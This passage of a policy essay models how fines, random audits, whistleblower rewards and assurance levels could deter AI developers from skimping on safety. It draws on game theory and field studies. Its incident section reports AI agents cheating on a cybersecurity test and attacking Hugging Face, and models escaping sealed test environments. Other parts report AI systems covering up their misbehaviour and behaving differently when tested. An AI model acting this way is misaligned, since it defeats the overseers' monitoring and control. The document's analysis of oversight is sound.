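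The developer might refuse to withdraw the model. *Article 101*, as reproduced on activeMind.legal, also allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 and for denying the Commission access to a model, both with the same 3 per cent maximum. A developer that would lose $1,000 million by withdrawing its model might therefore prefer to pay a $600 million fine and keep selling, unless it expected the Commission to fine it again.

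A developer could also find it cheaper to refuse an inspection than to allow it. If an inspection has a 0.8 chance of exposing skimping, and exposure would cost the developer $2,000 million, letting the inspectors in costs it $1,600 million on average. If refusing costs only $600 million, the developer would rather refuse. A regulator can prevent this by treating a refusal as proof of skimping and imposing the same fine and loss of market access.

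Lawsuits add to F only if someone has suffered harm and can prove the cause. Europe has made proof somewhat easier. Bauer notes that the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, gives claimants access to evidence. In some cases courts will also presume that a product was defective or caused the damage, unless the company shows otherwise. The EU withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in February 2025. Insurance can weaken the effect of lawsuits, because developers have less to fear if their insurers pay the damages. The recent exclusions leave more of the cost with developers, but also make it more likely that a victim of a small company gets nothing.

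A developer can also lose customers if they find out that it skimped on safety. If 5 per cent of the invented developer's customers left for a year, the developer would lose $1,000 million of sales and, at the same margin, $400 million of profit. This lost profit, the maximum fine and a six-month withdrawal from Europe add up to the $2,000 million that the running example assumes for F. The fine is less than a third of that total. A regulator can cheaply increase the reputational part by publishing what it finds, but it can't predict how customers will react, and many may not care about a danger that falls mostly on other people.

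### An accord without penalties

The United States has so far relied on a promise for the largest companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

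1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
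4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Gan adds that the accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results.

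Without a fine, the invented developer's main loss from a bad audit would be damage to its reputation, and only if the result became public. Suppose the result always becomes public and the developer loses the $400 million estimated above. Skimping would then cost it 200 + 400 = $600 million, and it would still gain $400 million. If the result stays with the board, F may be little more than the cost of repairs. The audits could still help directors who want to comply but do not know that their staff are cutting corners.

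The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. A law that made the audits compulsory would barely change the hypothetical developer's calculation unless it also imposed heavy losses on developers found to have concealed skimping.

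## Setting how often and how deeply to audit

A heavy penalty deters a developer only if auditors visit often enough and look hard enough. Deterring the hypothetical developer requires a detection probability of 0.4. Audits with a hit rate of 0.8 achieve this if they take place every second year on average. The regulator still has to choose the dates, keep auditing when it finds nothing, and decide how much work to put into each visit.

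### Why developers shouldn't know the date

Suppose inspectors visit the developer every July and see only what its staff are doing that month. The developer could run all the required checks in July and skimp for the other eleven months. It would keep eleven-twelfths of its $1,000 million gain, or about $917 million. After paying $200 million for concealment, it would be $717 million ahead, with no risk of a penalty.

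Air pollution in the United States follows a similar pattern. Many monitors sample the air for particles only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, the economist Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data, which also cover the days in between, and found that particle pollution was on average about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to time the reductions.

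Random dates solve this problem only if an audit could come at any time. If the regulator holds exactly one audit a year, a developer audited in March can skimp for the rest of the year. The regulator could instead draw lots every month, giving each developer a 5.6 per cent chance of an audit regardless of when it was last audited. Each developer's chance of at least one audit in a year would then be about 50 per cent.

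Surprise matters less when skimping leaves a lasting record. A tax inspector can examine last year's accounts at any time, and an AI auditor can do the same with computing logs if the developer cannot rewrite them. Surprise matters more when skimping leaves little trace, such as when reviewers approve changes without reading them carefully.

Offenders may also change their behaviour when they recognise an inspector. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, analysed 178,686 inspection records from Switzerland's largest regional bus operator. Inspectors in uniform caught 0.156 fewer fare evaders per hour than those in plain clothes, a difference of about 26 per cent of the average. Uniforms were not assigned at random, so the estimate depends on how well the study adjusts for differences between bus lines. The lower catch is also ambiguous, because passengers who see a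 uniform might buy a ticket or just get off the bus. Similarly, if an announced audit of a developer finds nothing, the developer may be complying or may only have avoided detection.

### The inspection game

The calculations so far use an audit rate that the regulator sets and keeps to. In practice, an agency may decide each year whether another audit is worth the money. Game theorists call this contest between an inspector and the party it inspects an inspection game.

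Suppose an audit of the invented developer costs the agency $20 million. A proven case is worth $100 million to the agency, perhaps because the legislature rewards proven cases with a larger budget. With a hit rate of 0.8, auditing a developer that skimps brings the agency an average of 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60 million. The developer gains $800 million from undetected skimping after the cost of concealment, and an audit reduces that gain by an average of 0.8 × 2,000 = $1,600 million.

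| Average result, $ million | The agency audits | The agency does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skimps | Developer −800, agency +60 | Developer +800, agency 0 |
| The developer complies | Developer 0, agency −20 | Developer 0, agency 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable:

1. If the agency always audits, the developer does better by complying.
2. If the developer always complies, the agency wastes $20 million on every audit and does better by stopping.
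3. If the agency never audits, the developer does better by skimping.
4. If the developer always skimps, the agency does better by auditing, and the cycle starts again.

The only stable outcome is one in which both sides are unpredictable. Each has to act in a way that leaves the other indifferent between its two options, because otherwise the other side would settle on the better one. If a is the audit rate and s is the probability that the developer skimps, the two conditions are

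800 − a × 1,600 = 0, so a = 0.5;

s × 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 0, so s = 0.25.

The agency therefore audits every second year on average, and the developer skimps a quarter of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Now suppose the legislature doubles the penalty to $4,000 million. An audit then costs a skimping developer $3,200 million on average, so the developer is indifferent at an audit rate of 800 / 3,200 = 0.25. The agency therefore does half as many audits. The penalty does not appear in the agency's condition, so the developer still skimps with probability s = 0.25. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) used this kind of game between criminals and the police to challenge the view that heavier punishment reduces crime.

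In general, if k is the cost of an audit and R is the value to the agency of a proven case,

a = (g − c) / (dF) and s = k / (dR).

In the game, each side's incentives affect only what the other side does, as Rauhut (2015) explains in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*. A legislature that wants less skimping must therefore change the agency's incentives. For example, if it halves the cost of an audit to $10 million, the developer skimps only an eighth of the time.

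Anything that makes the agency more reluctant to audit leads the developer to skimp more often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to an AI model that answers questions and a second model that decides whether to check the answers. The second model incurs an extra penalty when it challenges a good answer. The agency might likewise face complaints and lawsuits after auditing a compliant developer. If these cost it another $20 million each time, the developer would skimp 40 per cent of the time instead of 25.

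Agarwal and colleagues reduced false answers on programming tasks by as much as 52 per cent with an algorithm that kept adjusting the rewards for both models during training, but a legislature cannot revise its fines nearly that often.

The paradox also assumes that a proven case is worth the same to the agency whatever the size of the fine. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) makes this assumption explicit by ruling out any transfer of fines to the agency. If the agency instead kept 5 per cent of each fine, a proven case would be worth $100 million to it at the original penalty and $200 million at the doubled one. Doubling the penalty would then halve the rate of skimping to 12.5 per cent. But the agency would also profit from accusing developers that had done nothing wrong.

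*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. Franckx shows that the result also has limits when offenders can choose among several levels of compliance. A small change in the fines then affects only how often the agency inspects, but a large one can change which level offenders choose.

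### Binding the regulator to its audits

The paradox disappears if the agency can announce an audit rate and stick to it. According to Franckx, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen made this reply to Tsebelis. They thought it more realistic that the police would announce a policy first and keep to it, even if the police later preferred to do something else. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games* and consider it a natural fit for inspections.

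If the agency commits to an audit rate of 0.51, skimping leaves the developer 0.51 × 1,600 − 800 = $16 million worse off on average, so it complies every year. The audits cost an average of $10.2 million a year, $0.2 million more than in the game without commitment, and the rate of skimping falls from 25 per cent to zero. A heavier penalty also becomes useful again, because at $4,000 million the agency can achieve the same result with an audit rate of 0.26.

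| | Penalty | Audit rate | Rate of skimping | Yearly cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | $2,000 million | 0.50 | 25% | $10 million |
| Without commitment | $4,000 million | 0.25 | 25% | $5 million |
| With commitment | $2,000 million | 0.51 | 0 | $10.2 million |
| With commitment | $4,000 million | 0.26 | 0 | $5.2 million |

In their model of audits, Blocki and colleagues have the auditor commit to a policy in advance, because this gives the auditor a better result than any Nash equilibrium. They also argue that an audit scheme should work even if everyone knows its rules. The agency can publish the odds of an audit as long as it keeps the dates secret.

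The agency's commitment to an audit rate is hard to maintain once it has succeeded in making the developer comply. After several years in which every audit finds compliance, the agency's staff will want to do something more useful, and the legislature will see a chance to save money. If they quietly cut the rate to 0.25, the developer may not notice for a while, because three years without an audit has a 42 per cent chance of happening at that rate but also a 12 per cent chance at the promised rate of 0.51. The agency could make its promise more credible with a public lottery, a number of draws fixed by law and a budget that it cannot spend on anything else.

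A legislature also can't judge the agency by the number of offenders it catches. Few cases might mean that developers comply or that auditors barely look. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees how many offenders its agent detects but not how hard the agent monitors. In this model, heavier expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the most monitoring that the authority can get its agent to do. A legislature could reduce this problem by having a second team repeat some of the audits.

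### What people do in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the paradox with 196 people in Leipzig. In each of 30 rounds, half of the participants could steal from one another, and the other half acted as inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one person and earned 10 if that person had stolen. The penalty for getting caught was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

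According to the theory, people should steal half the time (5/10) at either penalty, and inspectors should check 83 per cent of the time (5/6) at the low penalty and 20 per cent (5/25) at the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds in each of two experiments, which used the penalties in opposite orders.

| | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
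|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| High penalty | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was high, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern in a computer simulation by making about half of each decision random. They conclude that punishment deters people because they do not reason as strategically as the theory assumes.

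This is some reassurance for a regulator that can't fully commit itself. But an AI developer can hire lawyers and economists to study its inspectors, and it would have far more at stake than the few euros the participants in Leipzig had. It may therefore behave more as the theory predicts than they did.

A regulator should also announce its audit rate, because people don't seem to infer it from the penalty. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take money intended for the German Red Cross, knowing the penalty but not the chance of detection. When another member had deliberately chosen the penalty, enforcers tended to combine a higher penalty with a higher chance of detection, although detection cost money. But on average, potential takers expected the chance of detection to be only about 3 percentage points higher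 at the largest penalty than at the smallest.

Potential takers disagreed with one another, which the average does not show. About a third thought a larger penalty went with more detection, and about a third thought it went with less. Larger penalties still reduced taking, so people did respond to the penalty itself. Friehe and colleagues conclude that policymakers who raise penalties may also have to give people clear and credible information about enforcement.

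### Frequent light checks or rare deep ones

Christiano's check of one case in 10,000 costs 100 times as much as the work it examines, so it adds 1 per cent to the total cost. Checking one case in 100 at the same cost as the work would also add 1 per cent, but the rarer check can be far more thorough.

Christiano was describing checks on an AI's proposals, not on companies. The AI in his design makes a vast number of decisions and tries to earn good ratings from its overseer, so its designers can in principle give a rare rating as much weight as they like. A regulator can't do the same with a company's penalty, because the company's assets limit what it can pay. If the invented developer were audited only once in 10,000 years, the penalty needed to deter it would be $800 million / (0.0001 × 0.8) = $10 trillion.

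However, the same reasoning works inside an audit, where there are many decisions to sample. Suppose the developer's reviewers approve 100,000 changes a year, 2 per cent of them without a proper check. An auditor who picks 80 approvals at random has a 1 − 0.98^80 = 0.80 chance of picking at least one that wasn't properly checked. If the reviewers neglect only 0.1 per cent of the changes, the auditor has to examine about 1,600 approvals for the same chance. This assumes that the auditor recognises a neglected check on seeing it, which depends on what an AI audit can find.

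Suppose a light audit of a whole company costs $2 million and has a 0.1 chance of finding skimping, while a deep audit costs $20 million and has a 0.8 chance. A deep audit every second year costs $10 million a year and gives a yearly detection probability of 0.4. Five light audits a year cost the same and give 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, so the two schedules seem equally good.

But five light checks are this effective only if each has an independent chance of detecting a violation. If inspectors read the same summary reports each time and the developer has falsified them, later checks will miss whatever the first one missed, and the detection probability will stay at 0.1. A deep audit works better against this kind of concealment because auditors can compare the reports with the original records and question the staff.

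A regulator can also use light checks to decide where to send the deep audits. Suppose a yearly light check flags 60 per cent of developers that skimp and 10 per cent of those that comply, and every flagged developer gets a deep audit. The detection probability is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the yearly cost for a compliant developer is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = $4 million. This is more effective and cheaper than doing deep audits in a random half of years. But if a developer that skimps learns to look compliant, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The light check therefore has to look for signs that are hard to fake, and the regulator still needs to do some deep audits purely at random.

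Rare audits also catch problems late. If audits came five years apart, a developer could replace its models many times between them. By the time auditors understood how the developer had tested a model, customers might no longer be using it.

### Random audits in the field

Governments have tried random audits on road builders, mayors, taxpayers and employers. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4 per cent. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Telling villages they would be audited reduced the missing money by about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third.

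The villages knew that an audit was coming, but that didn't ruin the experiment because a road built too thin would still be too thin when the auditors arrived. Even with an audit rate of 1, though, most of the money that would have gone missing still did. Villages that were certain to be audited also gave more of the paid work to relatives of project officials, so some of the corruption may have changed form. An AI developer might similarly shift its skimping to areas that auditors don't examine.

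Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audits by public lottery in 2003. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) compared municipalities audited at the same time. Corruption was 8 per cent lower in those that had been audited before, and legal action against corrupt officials was 20 per cent more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to fear of consequences such as prosecution, rather than fear of losing elections. The comparison probably understates the lottery's effect, because municipalities that had not been audited before also knew they might be next.

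*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Henrik Kleven and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on about 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent some taxpayers letters saying that they would be audited, or that they had a 50 per cent chance of being audited. People reported more income after an audit or a letter, and the letters threatening certain audits had a larger effect than those threatening a 50 per cent chance.

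Almost all of this effect was on income that taxpayers reported themselves. They hardly cheated on wages and other income that employers or banks also reported to the authority, so audits had little cheating to deter there. This suggests that a regulator could need fewer audits if it received independent reports on a developer, such as from the company that rents it computing power.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or companies' chances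 of survival.

Together these studies give good evidence that random audits change behaviour, but the changes were moderate and much of the misconduct continued. Audits may work even less well if the auditors depend on the companies they inspect. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat addressed this problem by changing how pollution auditors were paid.

### Auditing a few AI developers

A regulator of advanced AI has far fewer companies to watch than a tax authority, so it may be able to afford permanent inspectors. Stationing 30 people at each of six developers, at $500,000 per person per year, would cost $15 million per developer, 50% more than a deep audit every second year. The total of $90 million a year is nine times what the American testing centre CAISI received in fiscal 2026. The regulator would also have to find 180 qualified people in a field where they are scarce.

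Permanent inspectors would raise the audit rate to 1. If they were as good as a visiting team, the detection probability would be 0.8, and a penalty of $1,000 million would be enough to deter the invented developer. They would also remove the guessing game, because the regulator would no longer decide each year whether an audit was worth its cost. The main danger is that inspectors who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to report them. To reduce this risk, the regulator could rotate its inspectors and send in a separate team at random.

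A regulator will also learn slowly whether its audits work, because there are so few developers. The Californian study needed hundreds of workplaces to detect a 9.4 per cent fall in injuries. Six AI developers are too few, and their models and methods too different, for a comparison like that, and the worst accidents may be too rare to show whether audits prevent them.

A missed offence also does much more harm than a missed bus fare. If a quarter of bus passengers travel without a ticket, the operator loses some revenue. In the earlier tax example, skimping causes an expected harm of $2,000 million a year, so a developer that skimps a quarter of the time causes an expected harm of $500 million a year. The agency saves very little by comparison if it keeps the audit rate close to the minimum. A yearly audit would cost about $10 million more than one every second year, and would still deter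 the developer if its gain from skimping turned out to be $1,600 million instead of $1,000 million.

A penalty imposed after irreversible harm comes too late for the victims. The threat may still deter a developer that calculates carefully, but some people in Indonesia cheated even when they knew an audit was certain. At an audit rate of 0.5, a developer that ignores the threat would skimp for about two years on average before its first audit. In that time it could release a model that nobody can recall because other people have copied it.

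A regulator should therefore make audits certain for the most dangerous steps. It can require one before every release of a highly capable model and before such a model gets wide access to the developer's own systems, and use random audits for the everyday work in between. Because the developer will know roughly when a release audit is due and can prepare for it, the auditors have to test the exact version planned for release and examine the records from the months before.

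## Detecting skimping at a known developer

Auditors who arrive at the right moment still have to recognise skimping and prove it. Dai doubted that outsiders could do so and expected little help from insiders, because those who knew about the shortcuts would find ways to justify them.

Christiano's argument implies that the evidence exists, but neither of them explained how an inspector would get from a difference in behaviour to a proven case.

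Both could be right, because skimping may be observable in principle even if no auditor can prove it in time. The hit rate, d, is the product of three chances:

d = (chance of seeing the evidence) × (chance of recognising it as skimping) × (chance of proving it in time).

Each chance applies only if the auditor has succeeded at the step before. To reach the hit rate of 0.8 in the running example, all three have to be about 0.93. If each is 0.7, the hit rate is only 0.34, and even yearly audits fall short of the detection probability of 0.4 that deters the invented developer.

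*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer may replace a model three times while an auditor spends a year proving a case.

### Public progress and public promises

Suppose one developer in ten skimps in a given year. Of those that skimp, 60 per cent advance unusually fast, but so do 30 per cent of the honest ones, thanks to better methods, more chips or luck. The chance that a fast developer is skimping is then

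0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.18.

A regulator could reasonably use speed to decide whom to audit, but it could not fine anyone on this evidence, because more than four in five fast developers would be innocent.

Outsiders may not know how fast a developer is advancing. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

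METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, was able to include them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI that helped with the research.

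This partly answers Dai, who asked how anyone could rule out other explanations for fast progress. METR ruled one out, but it needed deep access and a developer that cooperated. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR was measuring speed, and an auditor would also have to show that a developer had gained speed by neglecting safety.

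Sometimes a reader with no special access can find a broken promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared versions of Anthropic's safety framework. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having publicly defined the fourth in the way it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current version did contain capability thresholds for the fourth. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. Although the documents were public, the two sides still disagreed about which promise counted.

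### Testing the product, and the Volkswagen case

Anyone with an account can test whether a released model's filters block dangerous requests and whether the model lies, and can compare the results with the developer's claims. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that such results reveal much about a model outside the test settings. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reports that a model tends to follow its rules more strictly when it notices that it is being tested.

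Volkswagen deliberately designed diesel cars to pass emissions tests. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the company had sold cars since the 2009 model year with software that recognised an official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

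Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads, and published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December it began a recall that it said would fix the fault. California's regulator then tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions.

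The cars' exhaust had contained the evidence for years before anyone measured it, and innocent explanations then delayed proof by another 16 months. The regulators succeeded without first finding the software because they could keep new cars off the market until the company explained itself.

An AI regulator could open ordinary accounts and use a model as customers do, so that the developer cannot tell which requests come from inspectors. But inspectors could not test a model this way if the developer uses it only internally. They would also miss skimping that leaves no sign in the product, such as when reviewers approve changes without reading them and the changes happen to be harmless.

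### Incidents and late reports

Two cases from 2026 show how long outsiders can wait to learn of an incident. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In the other, Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments that should have been sealed and entered outside organisations' systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack, a July report by Anadolu Agency on Anthropic's breaches, and Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

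| | Attack on Hugging Face | Breaches by Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July 2026 | During tests going back to April 2026 |
| Who disclosed it first | Hugging Face, the victim | Anthropic, the developer |
| When the public learned | 16 July | 30 July |
| Longest delay | 5 days | About 4 months |

These containment failures show that a developer may be slow to recognise its own part in an incident, though they do not prove that either company deliberately skimped on safety. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and four days after the victim had made it public. There was plenty of evidence to find, including more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's August report on the attack.

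A legal deadline for reporting incidents helps only partly. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, so a developer that skimps on monitoring will have fewer incidents to report. Outsiders can report an incident when they are the victims, as Hugging Face did, but they won't complain about a skipped evaluation that has not yet led to harm.

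### Employees who report skimping

Someone inside the company may know about that evaluation. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would let workers who lose their jobs after reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations seek reinstatement and back pay.

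Neither measure pays people to come forward. American securities law does, with rewards of 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in large cases. Suppose an AI law offered 10 per cent of a $600 million fine, or $60 million, and 20 employees of the invented developer knew about its skimping. If each saw a one-in-four chance that a report would lead to the fine, the reward would be worth $15 million on average to each of them. To match it, the developer would have to pay them $300 million in total. Its concealment cost would rise from $200 million to $500 million, and the detection probability needed to deter it would fall to

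(1,000 − 500) / 2,000 = 0.25.

The reward would have this effect even if nobody claimed it. The developer could respond by telling fewer people, but widespread skimping is hard to organise with only a few staff. Rewards might also attract weak or false reports, which would take up inspectors' time.

Employees may also want to talk to outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how risky that can feel. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

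Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, but the dispute could discourage other employees either way. SB 53 lists the people to whom employees can safely report, and private evaluators are not on the list. If a regulator wants evaluators to learn from staff, it could add them, at least when they are bound by a duty of confidentiality.

### Records, interviews and computing logs

An auditor with access to the company can compare what people say with what they did. Gomez and colleagues list sources an internal audit could use, including organisation charts, safety policies, system documents, incident records, staff interviews, monitoring logs and code. Their paper concerns auditors who report to the company's board, but an outside auditor would need much the same material.

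Suppose the invented developer states that 50 reviewers checked its 100,000 changes last year. At 1,800 working hours each, they had an average of 54 minutes per change. If the logs show that they usually approved a change within two minutes of opening it, the auditor has found a discrepancy. The developer could reply that most changes were trivial. The auditor would then have to review a random sample of the changes independently.

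Interviews can direct an auditor to the right records, but staff are not always good judges of their own work. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The Indian Express reports that in a later METR investigation, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's overall progress had only about doubled. Productivity and progress are different measures, but an auditor who heard only the employees' estimate could badly misjudge the company's progress.

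Staff may also sincerely believe that a shortcut was harmless, as Dai expected. An auditor will therefore learn more by asking them which checks they skipped on a particular day than by asking whether the company takes safety seriously.

Even good records may not prove an offence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other data, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a fine had depended on that threshold, this finding would hardly have been enough to impose it.

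Computing logs are more objective, since every training run and every monitoring program uses chips. An auditor can add up the recorded uses and check whether they account for all the developer's chips. This check has to be precise, because the invented developer saves only $250 million a year on computing power by skimping, about 4 per cent of the $6,000 million it spends on serving its users. If 5 per cent of its computing were unexplained, that could hide the whole saving.

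The logs also have to be genuine. A developer could alter them, and METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. It recommended protecting the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as critical security systems. A METR employee found several new weaknesses in these tools during three weeks at Anthropic, and a team of two from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Weak monitoring doesn't prove skimping, but leaving a known weakness unrepaired is much clearer evidence of it.

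### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. The levels differ in how much the auditors see and how much they take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
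| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; internal records, interviews, partial access to a model's workings | Negligence; selective use of test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
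| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. METR acknowledged this kind of limit after reviewing Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, saying that its own practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

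AAL-2 auditors gather most of their evidence themselves. They repeat some of the company's evaluations, read its release records and interview staff in several departments. They also use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers get, which would expose a developer that submitted a specially prepared model. But they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they did not sample resemble those they did.

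That assumption is a serious problem for the deterrence condition, because concealed skimping is a form of deception. AAL-2 should catch a careless developer, but catching a determined one 80% of the time probably requires AAL-3. If an AAL-2 audit finds concealed skimping only 30% of the time, yearly audits will deter the invented developer only if the penalty is at least $800 million / 0.3, or about $2,670 million.

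Even honest answers can mislead if the audit covers too little. Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors might examine a well-controlled flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. The developer might also loosen a filter or give a model new tools after the auditors leave, and an accurate finding would soon be out of date. Under AAL-3, auditors can inspect all of the company's activities and monitor them continuously, which addresses both problems. A very suspicious party would still not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes were extremely high. For those cases, the paper proposes AAL-4, which is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between rival countries and includes rewards for people who reveal hidden computing power.

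In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. With significant investment soon, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments. They therefore have some interest in the growth of auditing, but this makes their caution about its present limits more credible.

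Missing methods and developers' limits on what auditors can see hold auditors back more than cost does. The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Even if the last estimate is ten times too low, the cost is small compared with the $1 billion that the hypothetical developer gains by skimping.

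### Evaluators inside the companies

Resident evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise on 12 September. By late November, both companies had started doing so, but on quite different terms.

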